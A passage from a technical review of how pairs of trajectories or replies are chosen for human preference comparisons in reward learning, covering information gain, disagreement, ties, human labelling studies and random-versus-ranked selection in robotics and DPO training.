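$$z^* = (\mu, \sigma), \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[f(\xi_\theta)\right], \qquad \sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\left[f(\xi_\theta)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is a set of reward weights drawn from the posterior, $\xi_\theta$ is the best trajectory for those weights, and $f$ gives its features. The two features in the example are the distance from the stack and the carrying height. If $\mu = (0, 0.5)$ and $\sigma = (0, 0.3)$, the robot would always bring the dishes to the stack, but the carrying height would vary with the weights.

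People can't observe $z^*$, so they guess at it from the questions. They assume that the robot is unsure about the features that differ between the two trajectories and has settled the ones that stay the same.

A question chosen only to show the person what the robot has learned would compare two similar trajectories that both stack the dishes, at slightly different heights. The robot would learn almost nothing from the answer. The researchers therefore choose questions that balance showing what the robot has learned with getting a useful answer. In the example, one trajectory stays low and stacks the dishes, while the other starts high and comes down to stack them. The heights differ enough to make the answer useful, and both trajectories show that the robot has learned where the dishes go.

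The team tested this approach in simulations, online surveys and user studies with a physical robot. People learned no more about the robot's progress from questions chosen purely for information gain than from random questions. With the combined approach, they could follow its progress, and the robot learned about as quickly as with standard methods. It is therefore fair to call some informative questions "misleading", but random questions were no better on this measure.

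The team also proved that, as the interaction goes on, its method moves towards questions that reveal what the robot has learned. Such questions have to show trajectories close to what the robot would do. This could help with the late-stage problem that Dennler and colleagues identified, where a robot that has already learned what someone wants keeps showing mediocre behaviour.

### Easy to use but least preferred

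In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), Dennler, Shi and colleagues asked 14 people to teach two robots. A JACO arm handed them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and a small tabletop robot called Blossom made gestures to express happiness, sadness and anger. Participants ranked three trajectories at a time. For each robot, they spent five minutes with each of three methods: information gain, CMA-ES and CMA-ES-IG.

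After each method, participants rated how easy it was to use and how much the robot had adapted to them, on scales from 0 to 8. After finishing with each robot, they ranked the methods, with 2 points for the best and 0 for the worst.

| Method | Ease of use | Adaptation | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 5.13 | 4.48 | 0.63 |
| CMA-ES | 4.87 | 4.69 | 0.89 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.50 | 5.18 | 1.48 |

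CMA-ES-IG was significantly easier to use than CMA-ES (p = 0.016). Both methods search for better behaviour in the same way, but CMA-ES-IG shows people trajectories that differ more from each other. This suggests that people benefit from seeing more varied trajectories. The team measured variety using features that a neural network learned from recorded movements, so distances between such features seem to reflect at least some of what people notice.

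Information gain came second for ease and last in the overall ranking. Dennler and colleagues attribute this to a lack of visible progress. The adaptation ratings fit this explanation, as CMA-ES-IG scored significantly higher than information gain (p = 0.009).

Participants gave the ease ratings once per method, in response to statements about teaching the robot as a whole, so the ratings are weaker evidence about individual comparisons than those Bıyık and colleagues collected. One statement was that it was easy to make the robot behave as the participant wanted. Someone could disagree with it because the robot wasn't improving, even if every set of trajectories was easy to rank. We therefore can't conclude from the small difference between information gain and CMA-ES which method's trajectories were easier to compare.

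### Details that people miss

How people judge even well-chosen pairs depends on what they notice. For *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people who had each compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. The pairs came from nine varied trajectories and appeared in random order, so the difficulties participants had weren't due to a selection score. Participants took 15 minutes on average, or about 26 seconds per pair. They then watched a recording of their screen and explained their choices.

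Several participants had trouble forming criteria. One first thought the robot must never knock a can over, then saw that it could pick up a fallen can and gave collisions less weight. Others couldn't tell whether a path was long, because they didn't know how long paths usually were. Participants also overlooked details, such as a light collision between a can and the table. Some lost concentration, and one called the task "incredibly tedious".

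Changing criteria are a particular problem for methods that use earlier answers to choose each query. These methods usually assume that all the answers come from one fixed reward function. If people are still working out what they want, their early answers can lead the program to choose the wrong queries.

Lyu and colleagues built a labelling system to address these problems. It starts with pairs from different groups of trajectories, so people see the range of possible behaviour before making closer comparisons. It also marks key moments in the videos, shows how unusual a trajectory is on some features, and suggests a break when someone gives a different answer to a repeated query.

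The team then split 42 new participants into two equal groups, one using FARPLS and the other an ordinary interface. Everyone compared 105 different pairs and saw 10 of them a second time. People gave the same answer on 89% of the repeats with FARPLS and 79% with the ordinary interface (p = 0.005). If we ignore ties and assume that each person has stable preferences but sometimes misreports them, these rates imply that people misreported about 6% of their answers with FARPLS and 12% with the ordinary interface.

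People using FARPLS also took longer to answer, at about 16 seconds per query compared with 12 for the ordinary interface. In the time the ordinary-interface group needed for 115 answers, the FARPLS group would have given about 83. The study also can't show how much the order of the pairs contributed to the improvement, because the FARPLS group had all of its other features too. Participants did rate the order highly, at 6.2 out of 7, for helping them establish criteria.

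Confidence was a poor guide to what people had noticed. The groups didn't differ significantly in how confident they felt, yet of the 21 people with the ordinary interface, 18 had overlooked the robot's power use, 14 the contact force and 8 the angle between the gripper and the can. Nobody had overlooked collisions. The angle is visible in a video, but power use and contact force are almost impossible to see.

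This makes ease ratings weaker evidence that a pair is reasonable to compare. Someone who considers only collisions may find a comparison easy because they missed the details that would have made it hard. Repeating the query won't necessarily reveal this, since the person may miss the same details again.

### Which scores agree with people

Volume removal's top-ranked pairs don't differ visibly enough, and people aren't confident in their answers about them. Predictive entropy probably has the same problems, because it also gives the top score to two copies of the same clip, but none of these studies tested it with people.

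Pairs chosen by disagreement do poorly on labeller confidence. The human evidence comes from a small number of labels by researchers who were testing their own alternatives, but it agrees with the results from simulated teachers. No one asked labellers whether they could see a difference between the two trajectories in a pair, so it is still unclear whether disagreement selects pairs that look alike.

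Choosing pairs by information gain usually produces pairs that people can tell apart and judge, at least when the reward is a weighted sum of features and people have already thought about those features. It is worse at producing questions that make sense to people. Participants learned little about the robot from the questions, and they ranked information gain last when they could choose between methods.

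CLARIFY has the best evidence that people answer confidently and correctly. CMA-ES-IG did best on visible progress, but it generates sets of trajectories for people to rank instead of scoring pairs from a pool.

There is hardly any evidence on whether any of the scores meets the remaining requirement, that the difference within a pair should bear on the task. The studies by Bıyık and Mu largely avoided the issue by having people rank the features first or by telling them what to look for. A robot in someone's home would have to ask its questions without that help.

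### A direct test

All these comparisons used each method's favourite pairs. They can show that people prefer one method's favourites to another's, but not whether a higher score goes with a more reasonable pair. For that, people would have to rate pairs from the whole range of a score:

1. Take a large pool of pairs from one point in training and compute the selection score for each.
2. Sort the pairs by score, divide them into ten equal groups, and draw 20 pairs at random from each group.
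3. Add some pairs of identical clips, to see how often people report a difference that isn't there, and repeat some of the other pairs.
4. Show the pairs in random order to people who don't know the scores and have no stake in the result.
5. For each pair, ask whether they can see a difference, whether it matters for the task, which clip they prefer and how sure they are.
6. Plot the average ratings for each of the ten groups.

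The plot matters because a rank correlation could be misleading here. Information gain is close to zero both for very easy comparisons, such as a robot striding upright against one flat on its back, and for impossible ones, such as two identical clips. The low end of the range therefore mixes the easiest pairs with the hardest, so the correlation between score and ease could be weak even if people found every top-ranked pair easy. It is more useful to compare the top group with the average of all ten groups, which estimates how people would rate random pairs.

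Researchers should run the test both early and late in training, because the scores change as the reward model learns. The test also can't show whether a question makes sense to the person, since that depends on what the robot has already asked. To find that out, researchers would need to follow complete teaching sessions and occasionally ask people what they think the robot has learned.

If three people rated each of the 200 pairs and spent 20 seconds per pair, the rating would take only a little over three hours of their time in total.

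## Do easy comparisons teach enough?

People answer easy pairs more reliably, but a predictable answer teaches the learner nothing. Bıyık and colleagues argue that a good question can be both easy and informative, because information gain favours pairs where the learner can't predict the answer but the person is sure of it. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) argue that people reveal their exact trade-offs only in choices where they are almost indifferent, which are probably the hardest.

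The two positions are compatible. Which matters more depends on how noisy the answers are, how much the learner already knows, and whether the program records or discards ties.

### Why clear decisions can't reveal a trade-off

Laidlaw and Russell study a program that watches someone make decisions and doesn't ask questions. In their running example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The argument has five steps:

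1. **One number describes the doctor's preferences.** Treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack costs $c$, and failing to treat one who is costs $1-c$. Any other set of costs reduces to this form, provided that correct decisions cost less than mistakes.
2. **That number is a threshold.** If the chance of a heart attack is $q$, treating has an expected cost of $c(1-q)$ and not treating has an expected cost of $(1-c)q$. The doctor should treat whenever $q \geq c$.
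3. **Decisions on either side of the threshold reveal it.** If the doctor treats a patient with a 12% chance of a heart attack but not one with an 8% chance, $c$ lies between 0.08 and 0.12.
4. **The program needs enough cases near the threshold.** To estimate $c$ to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to observe
$$m \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$
decisions, where $p_c$ is roughly the density of cases around $c$.
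5. **Without uncertainty there are no such cases.** If tests always show whether a patient is having a heart attack, $q$ is always 0 or 1. Every sensible doctor then makes the same decisions, whatever their $c$.

If all values of $q$ are equally common, $p_c$ is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% probability. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, the bound rises to 738. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

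The basic result assumes that the program is given $q$ for every patient and that the doctor never makes a mistake. Laidlaw and Russell relax the second assumption for doctors who consistently ignore some of the data. If the program isn't given which data the doctor ignores, the bound grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$, and the proof needs an extra smoothness condition. But if the doctor's decisions are known only to be close to optimal on average, even unlimited data can't determine $c$ exactly. This is probably because mistakes near the threshold do very little harm, so a nearly optimal doctor can make many of them.

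In an appendix, Laidlaw and Russell compare their result with that of Bıyık and colleagues. They accept that decisions near the threshold are probably the hardest, but point out that nobody can recover the preference exactly without them. They conclude that a trade-off exists between how easy a decision is for the person and how precisely it identifies what the person wants.

"Uncertain" here refers to the facts of the case, so a decision can be uncertain without being difficult. A patient's case is most uncertain when the chance of a heart attack is 50%, but a doctor who treats anyone above 10% would treat that patient without hesitation.

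### An exchange rate between speed and safety

The same argument applies to comparisons of trajectories. Suppose a robot arm carries coffee past someone sitting at a table. Each query shows a fast run and a slower one that stays 10 cm further from the person. The robot has to learn $w$, the number of seconds of delay that the extra distance is worth. Suppose $w$ lies between 0 and 10 and its true value is 4.

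Lopsided pairs give only loose bounds on $w$. If the safer run takes 1 second longer, the person chooses it, so $w$ is above 1. If it takes 9 seconds longer, the person chooses the fast run, so $w$ is below 9. If the person never makes mistakes, repeating these two questions wouldn't narrow the range.

Near-ties are much more informative. Asking about delays of 3.9 and 4.1 seconds would place $w$ between those values. The robot doesn't know where the near-ties are, but it can find them by always asking about the middle of the remaining range. The first delays would be 5, 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375 seconds, and after seven answers the range is less than 0.1 seconds wide. Choosing questions this way is much more efficient than watching, and for the doctor's threshold, four questions would replace the 74 observed decisions.

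In these near-ties, one run is visibly faster and the other visibly keeps further away, and the person finds the choice hard because these advantages cancel out. In the plate-reaching example from Bıyık and colleagues, by contrast, the choice is hard because the two speeds are almost the same.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give a formula that separates these cases. They study reward models for language models, but the formula applies to any Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of features. It gives the Fisher information, which measures how precisely answers determine an unknown number. For the coffee robot, one answer provides

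$$I = \beta^2 a^2\, p(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(aw-g)}},$$

where $a$ is the extra distance in units of 10 cm, $g$ is the delay in seconds, $p$ is the chance that the person picks the safer run, and $\beta$ is how consistently they answer. After $n$ such answers, the estimate of $w$ has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{nI}$.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest for a tie, and $a^2$ is large when the runs differ a lot. If the extra distance shrinks from 10 cm to 1 cm and the delay shrinks in proportion, the pair is still a tie, but an answer is 100 times less informative. The ideal pair therefore has large differences that cancel out. In practice this has a limit, because people may find very different runs harder to compare.

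### A quiet person and a noisy one

Suppose a quiet person has a $\beta$ of 4 and a noisy person has a $\beta$ of 0.5. The table shows how often each picks the run they truly prefer, and how informative the answer is compared with an answer about an exact tie. The gap is the difference in value between the two runs, in seconds. The extra distance is always 10 cm.

| Gap | Quiet: correct | Quiet: information | Noisy: correct | Noisy: information |
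|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100% | – | 100% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 42% | 56% | 98% |
| 1 | 98% | 7% | 62% | 94% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 0.1% | 73% | 79% |
| 4 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0 | 88% | 42% |

A gap of zero is the most informative for both people, but the size of the gap matters much more for the quiet one. To estimate $w$ with a standard error of 0.1 seconds, the robot needs about 25 answers from the quiet person if every pair is a tie, and about 350 if every gap is 1 second. From the noisy person, it needs about 1,600 answers with ties and about 1,700 with 1-second gaps. Easier questions therefore require only slightly more answers from a noisy person, and may be the better choice if they are also quicker to answer.

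The result changes if the pairs involve no trade-off. Suppose both runs take equally long, so everyone prefers the safer one. A person who never makes mistakes reveals nothing about $w$ by choosing it. But someone who follows the logistic rule occasionally picks the wrong run, and does so less often the more they value distance. Such an answer is most informative when $\beta$ times the gap is about 2.4, where the person picks the safer run 92% of the time. That is a gap of 0.6 seconds for the quiet person and 4.8 seconds for the noisy one.

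This is why Shen and colleagues recommend pairs with moderate differences in reward. They compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player's strength. Adding a delay that cancels out the advantage would still make the answer more than three times as informative. Learning from the rate of mistakes also works only if the program knows $\beta$ and people's mistakes follow the logistic curve.

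People's answers can also be noisy because they don't notice what matters. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the relevant difference is hidden. In both cases, people choose each option about half the time, and the Bradley-Terry model treats both as small differences in reward.

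In Xing's model, $\beta$ measures how much attention people pay to the difference within a particular pair. When attention is low, information grows with the square of $\beta$, so if a poor camera angle reduces $\beta$ to a tenth, the robot needs about 100 times as many answers. The predictive entropy of a tie stays at 1 bit whatever the value of $\beta$, so it can't be used to detect the drop in attention. Xing points out that choosing queries more cleverly can't make up for a lack of attention unless the new queries raise it. Improving the camera angle might help more than improving the selection score.

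### Easy at first, hard later

The questions change as the robot learns, even if it always asks about the middle of the remaining range. The table compares the first question with one asked after the robot has narrowed $w$ to between 3.5 and 4.5. All values in the range are equally likely in both cases.

| Range of $w$ | Person | Correct answers | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Quiet | 97% | 0.88 |
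| 0 to 10 | Noisy | 75% | 0.26 |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | Quiet | 72% | 0.19 |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | Noisy | 53% | 0.004 |

The robot can't predict the answer to any of these questions. Early on, this is because it knows so little about $w$. Most values of $w$ are far from 5, so a quiet person can usually answer the first question easily. In this case, Bıyık and colleagues are right that a question can be both easy and informative.

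Later, the robot can predict the answer to every easy question. With a delay of 3 seconds, the quiet person would answer correctly 97% of the time, but the robot would gain only 0.02 bits of information, about a ninth of what it gains from the harder question. To become more precise, it has to ask about near-ties, as Laidlaw and Russell argue. For the noisy person, the robot can learn hardly anything more with reasonable effort, so it makes more sense to stop asking.

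How precisely the robot must estimate $w$ depends on the task. If it can only choose between routes with delays of 2 and 7 seconds, narrowing $w$ to between 3.5 and 4.5 is enough.

### What happens to a tie

The logistic rule assumes that even the smallest difference in value has some effect on the answer. But people may not notice differences below a certain size. Suppose the person with the coffee robot can't say which run is better when the gap is under half a second, but always answers correctly when it is larger. The robot knows that $w$ is between 3.5 and 4.5.

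A delay of 4 seconds is now useless, because the gap is always below the person's limit. A delay of 3.5 seconds works better. If $w$ is above 4, the person chooses the safer run, and if it is below 4, they see a tie. How much the robot learns depends on what it does with the tie:

| If the person sees a tie | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| They say so, and the program records it | 1 |
| They skip the query, and the program discards it | 0.5 |
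| They have to choose, and guess | 0.31 |

The most informative gap is therefore at the edge of what the person can judge, and recording ties doubles the value of asking there.

Bıyık and colleagues tested whether learning from ties helps, using 100 simulated users who could answer "About Equal". In one version the program learned from these answers, and in the other it ignored them and removed the query from the pool. Using the ties made learning faster for the simulated car, the capsule-throwing robot and the Fetch arm. It made very little difference for the abstract control system. The benefit appeared with both information gain and volume removal.

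The best-known evidence for near-ties is the B-Pref result for the four-legged robot. With a budget of 2,000 queries, Lee and colleagues found that choosing pairs by disagreement or predictive entropy produced more ties from the simulated teacher than random or coverage sampling, but the agents still reached higher returns.

Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain queries give the reward model a lot of information, but the ties among those queries may not have helped. A tie counts as half a vote each way, so it doesn't change a reward model that already predicts a 50% chance of either answer. Predictive entropy selects exactly such pairs, so most of its advantage probably came from queries where the teacher stated a preference. Ties can teach more when pairs are selected by disagreement between models, because they correct any model that confidently predicted a preference.

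Another B-Pref result suggests that recording ties is better than forcing a choice, even if the choice is always correct. On the four-legged robot, agents did better with the teacher that declared ties than with the perfect teacher. One possible reason is that the loss function gives a vote the same weight whether the preferred segment is slightly better or much better. A forced choice on a near-tie would therefore push the two predicted returns too far apart.

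These results apply to a teacher that recognises every tie. Lee and colleagues also found that wrong answers often hurt performance, including those from the noisy teacher, which makes most of its mistakes on close pairs. People who guess on near-ties are more like the noisy teacher.

### Only the clearest pairs

CLARIFY provides evidence from the opposite extreme, a test that favours easy pairs as much as possible. Its simulated teacher skips near-ties, so the reward model learns nothing from them. If ease were all that mattered, the best strategy would be to ask only about the pairs most likely to get an answer.

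Mu and colleagues tried this by replacing CLARIFY's random filter with a rule that selects only the pairs estimated most likely to be clear. The table shows the trained agents' success rates, with standard deviations.

| Task | CLARIFY | Clearest pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a dial | 77.5% ± 3.0 | 61.3% ± 5.3 |
| Sweep into a hole | 68.0% ± 3.2 | 48.6% ± 10.7 |

If these averages cover six runs each, as in the main benchmark, both differences are more than four times their standard error and are very unlikely to be due to chance. On the sweeping task, taking only the clearest pairs also did worse than choosing by disagreement with no filter, which reached 61% even though the teacher skipped about three quarters of the pairs it was shown.

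Mu and colleagues think the clearest pairs were too similar to each other. This is plausible because the rule estimates clarity from the distance between two segments' embeddings. The greatest distances are probably between very good and very bad segments, so the teacher may have repeatedly compared success with obvious failure. A reward model trained on such pairs can distinguish a turned dial from an untouched one, but the pairs provide little evidence about which of two half-successful attempts is better, and an agent needs that information to improve.

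The coffee example suggests another explanation. Once the reward model can predict the answers to the clearest pairs, more of them add almost nothing, however varied they are. CLARIFY's full method avoids this by choosing the pairs with the highest disagreement from those that pass the filter. Ranking pairs by clarity alone removes both this step and the variety, and the experiment can't show which loss mattered more. Researchers could test this by taking the clearest pairs from many different groups of behaviour, with and without the disagreement step.

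## Does ranking pairs beat choosing them at random?

Choosing pairs at random takes almost no work. Nobody has to train an ensemble or maintain a posterior, and people don't have to wait while a program scores candidates. A program can also generate all the pairs before anyone starts answering (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025, *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*).

Random pairs are also unbiased, because they contain the same mix of behaviour as the candidate pool. If the robot turns left in 10% of the pool, it turns left in about 10% of the clips people see. Ranking shifts the mix towards whatever scores highly, including pairs that do so only because the score is wrong.

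Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) give another reason to doubt that ranking helps, this one specific to language models. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, they argue that a modern language model has learned so much from web text that it needs little steering. They say that comparing the model's own replies to a prompt is already informative, so choosing pairs at random provides "cheap diversity" and ranking them adds little.

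Ranking pairs may also save little money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers for an Atari game took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. A ranking that halved the number of answers would save $18 per run. The saving would be much larger if doctors had to give the answers.

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose every pair is either useful or useless. Let $f$ be the share of useful pairs in the pool and $h$ the share among the top-ranked pairs. Collecting $n$ useful answers takes $n/f$ random queries or $n/h$ ranked ones, so ranking saves a fraction

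$$1 - \frac{f}{h}$$

of the queries. If 80% of the pool is useful, even a perfect ranking saves only 20%. If 5% is useful, a mediocre ranking with $h = 0.4$ saves 88%. The same mediocre ranking would double the number of queries in the 80% pool. Sceptics think that $f$ is high or that $h$ is hardly any higher.

### Robots and games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested this directly by replacing disagreement with random choice and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Each run used 700 answers from a simulated teacher on eight simulated robotics tasks, and 5,500 on seven Atari games. They averaged five runs for each robotics task and usually three for each Atari game. The teacher always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

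Ranking pairs by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. The team reported learning curves but no average effect, so the test shows that ranking can hurt but not how much it helps or hurts overall.

They also tested a single reward model with random pairs. An ensemble's average is a steadier reward than one model's output, and its disagreement is used to select pairs. Comparing an ensemble that ranks pairs with a single model that doesn't would therefore attribute the benefit of averaging to the ranking.

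Four years later, Lee and colleagues got a more favourable result with PEBBLE on a walking four-legged robot. Over ten runs, agents reached higher returns when the program selected pairs by disagreement or predictive entropy than when it picked them at random. Coverage sampling, which only spreads the queries out, was no better than random choice and took longer. But this comparison covered a single task, and the team concluded overall that the effects of such design choices depend on the task.

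Some later papers treat the question as settled. For example, Ni and colleagues write that sampling by disagreement or entropy outperforms random sampling on complex tasks, and cite one earlier paper.

Shin and colleagues report the most detailed numbers, from tests with fixed recordings and an error-free simulated teacher. In the mazes, the reward model started with five random pairs, and the program then chose one more per round. For the running cheetah, the model started with 50 pairs, and the program added ten per round. The table shows scores averaged over three runs for the five tasks on which the reward matters most, on the scale from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the true reward.

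| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain | Dropout disagreement | Dropout information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Cheetah, random recordings | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Traffic merging | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |
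| Average | 87.1 | 97.5 | 102.3 | 71.9 | 69.4 |

Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement scored 15 to 25 points higher than choosing at random on four tasks and 21 points lower on traffic merging. According to the paper's discussion, it did better on all five, but the paper's results contradict this. Across all 16 tasks in the benchmark, it scored higher on 14, though several of those differences were less than two points and many of the benchmark's tasks barely depend on the reward.

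The high average for ensemble information gain comes from the kitchen task. Without that task, information gain averages 88 and random choice averages 89. Training on the true reward earns only about 0.3 points on the kitchen task, so a difference of 0.1 points moves the score by about 33.

Six people then taught an agent to reach a goal in the medium maze. Each answered 100 random queries, and the methods chose from those answered pairs. Choosing pairs by disagreement again did best, with a return of 122.6 compared with 134.6 for the true reward.

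More recent work on trajectories gives less reason to focus on selection. *LEMUR* (2026) trains agents for teachers who want different things, such as a cheetah that runs fast or one that saves energy. In its experiments, segment length mattered more than the method of selecting queries. The agent also learned adequate behaviour for both teachers from 260 answers each instead of the usual 3,900, which suggests that many of those answers weren't needed. In Zhou and Biyik's tests with crowdsourced human answers, none of the five learning methods did better with chosen pairs than with random ones.

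### Random pairs against one ranking rule

With language models, a query is a prompt with two replies. Many teams train on people's choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

Oh and colleagues compared random and ranked pairs during DPO training. They used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and three sets of prompts, which covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The model wrote several replies to each prompt, and an AI judge compared the chosen pairs. The ranking rule had two steps:

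1. Keep the prompts for which the model's replies have the highest entropy, estimated as
$$H \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log \pi(y_m \mid x),$$
where $\pi(y_m \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to its own reply $y_m$ to prompt $x$, and $M$ is the number of replies.
2. Among those prompts, choose the pairs of replies with the largest difference in implicit reward, the reward that DPO infers from how training has changed the model's probabilities.

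The main measure was the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the trained model's reply to one from the same model before preference training. The table shows the six comparisons that used judges from the GPT-5 family, each averaged over three runs.

| Prompts | Model | Judge | Random pairs | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama, 3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3, 1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
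| Harmlessness | Gemma, 2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| General | Qwen2.5, 7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| General | Qwen2.5, 7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General | Qwen2.5, 7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

Random pairs did better in all six rows, and in four of them the gap is more than three times its standard error. Training the 7B model on ranked pairs left its replies about as good as they were before training. Random pairs had the higher win rate in 17 of the full set of 27 comparisons, which includes those with weaker judges. With the best judges, ranking made the results worse, although the team summarises the findings as little or no benefit from ranking.

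Ranking seemed to help preserve accuracy on standard benchmarks in one case. When Gemma trained on harmlessness with the Beaver reward model as judge, its accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points on average with random pairs and stayed the same with ranked ones. The standard deviation of 15.9 points is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and two losing almost nothing. Oh and colleagues suggest that ranking may prevent such collapses in fragile models. On the general prompts, however, ranked and random pairs each produced average losses of more than 9 points in three of the nine comparisons. With so few runs, the difference on harmlessness could be due to chance.

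We can also learn little from the evidence about the scores in earlier sections, because the rule's second step selects replies that the model already rates as very different in quality, whereas disagreement and information gain select pairs whose answers are uncertain. The team lists the use of a single ranking strategy as a limitation.

### Large quality gaps

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared more selection rules and found large differences between them. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families wrote replies. An ensemble of small networks predicted each reply's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction. A selection rule then picked two replies, a large language model judged them, and the ensemble learned from the result.

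The team used the answers from each rule to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO, then tested it on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general quality. They also used these answers to train a separate reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, a set of comparisons with known answers. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a scale of 0 to 100.

| How the rule picks two replies | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
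|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax: most uncertain predicted preference | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling: each reply is the best under one random draw from the posterior | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB: a safe favourite and its strongest rival | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS: the best reply under one draw and the worst under another | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB: largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
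| DeltaQwen: always a 32B model's reply against a 0.6B model's | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The team counted a difference as significant if it was at least 0.8 points for the fine-tuned model or 2 points for the reward model. InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB come from research on bandits, problems in which a learner must find good options from limited trials. All three did worse than random choice for fine-tuning. For the reward model, InfoMax's lead of 1.9 points was just below the threshold.

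DRTS and DeltaUCB did much better. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs they selected worked better than fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones. The reduction in data was smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the score from training on the full dataset without active selection. Random pairs also did well with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, but only in large numbers.

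Melikidze and colleagues explain that bandit methods tend to compare two strong replies. This is a good way to find the best reply, but DPO then pushes the model away from a reply that was nearly as good. When one reply is much better than the other, the model learns to imitate a good reply and avoid a bad one.

DeltaQwen's results suggest that much of this benefit comes from the replies themselves, not from the judge's answers. DeltaQwen uses no judge and assumes that the larger model's reply is better, yet it had the best fine-tuning result. The same data were by far the worst for training the reward model, which has to learn what makes a reply good. CLARIFY had a similar problem when it queried only the clearest pairs.

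### Near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, select almost the opposite kind of pair. They want a reward model that predicts the preferred reply in as many pairs as possible. They argue that if the model is already confident about which reply is better, finding out exactly how much better wastes answers.

Let $g$ be the size of the estimated gap in reward between two replies, and $w$ the uncertainty about it. DeltaUCB amounts to ranking pairs by $g + w$, and Zhao and Jun rank them by $w - g$. InfoMax takes the difference between the highest and lowest plausible probability of a preference, $\Phi(g+w) - \Phi(g-w)$, where $\Phi$ is the logistic curve. Suppose there are two pairs with the same uncertainty:

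| Pair | DeltaUCB | Zhao and Jun | InfoMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie: $g = 0.2$, $w = 1$ | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.46 |
| Lopsided: $g = 3$, $w = 1$ | 4 | −2 | 0.10 |

DeltaUCB picks the lopsided pair, while the other two rules pick the near-tie. Both DeltaUCB and Zhao and Jun's rule still beat random choice in their own experiments, so a single answer can't cover all ranking rules.

Zhao and Jun tested their rule on recorded preferences about helpful and harmless replies. They used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to turn the text into features and trained only a weighted sum of those features. They requested answers in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random choice and four other methods. The paper plots these results but doesn't state how much more accurate the rule was.

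They also used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts, and judged the picks with two larger reward models. Their rule again beat every other method on average, but some of the confidence intervals included zero.

A theoretical example shows how large the benefit could be. Suppose a learner has to identify the preferred option in each of 100 unrelated pairs, where the gap is 1 in 99 pairs and 0.1 in the other. Establishing which option is better takes roughly $1/g^2$ answers for a gap of $g$, so the hard pair needs about 100 answers and each of the others needs about one. A learner that spreads its queries evenly therefore needs about 10,000 answers, 100 for each pair, while one that concentrates on the unresolved pair needs about 200. Zhao and Jun prove this difference, up to constant and logarithmic factors, for an existing method that spreads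 its queries almost evenly, as random choice would.

The example assumes that people make independent mistakes each time they see the same pair. If someone always gives the same answer to a pair, asking again gives the learner no new information. The example also gives the near-tie the same importance as the other pairs, although getting it wrong would usually do the least harm.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos found a similarly large saving in a simulation without a language model. They gave 100 items hidden values and tried to recover them from noisy comparisons. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, runs in rounds like a chess tournament, using the results so far to choose pairs with a high value of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the first item wins. Despite the method's name, $p(1-p)$ is closer to predictive entropy than to information gain.

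Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley-Terry model trained on random pairs needed more than 17,500 to overtake it. There are 4,950 possible pairs, so the random method needed more than three comparisons per pair on average. The two methods also turn answers into values differently, so the choice of pairs may not account for the full sevenfold difference.

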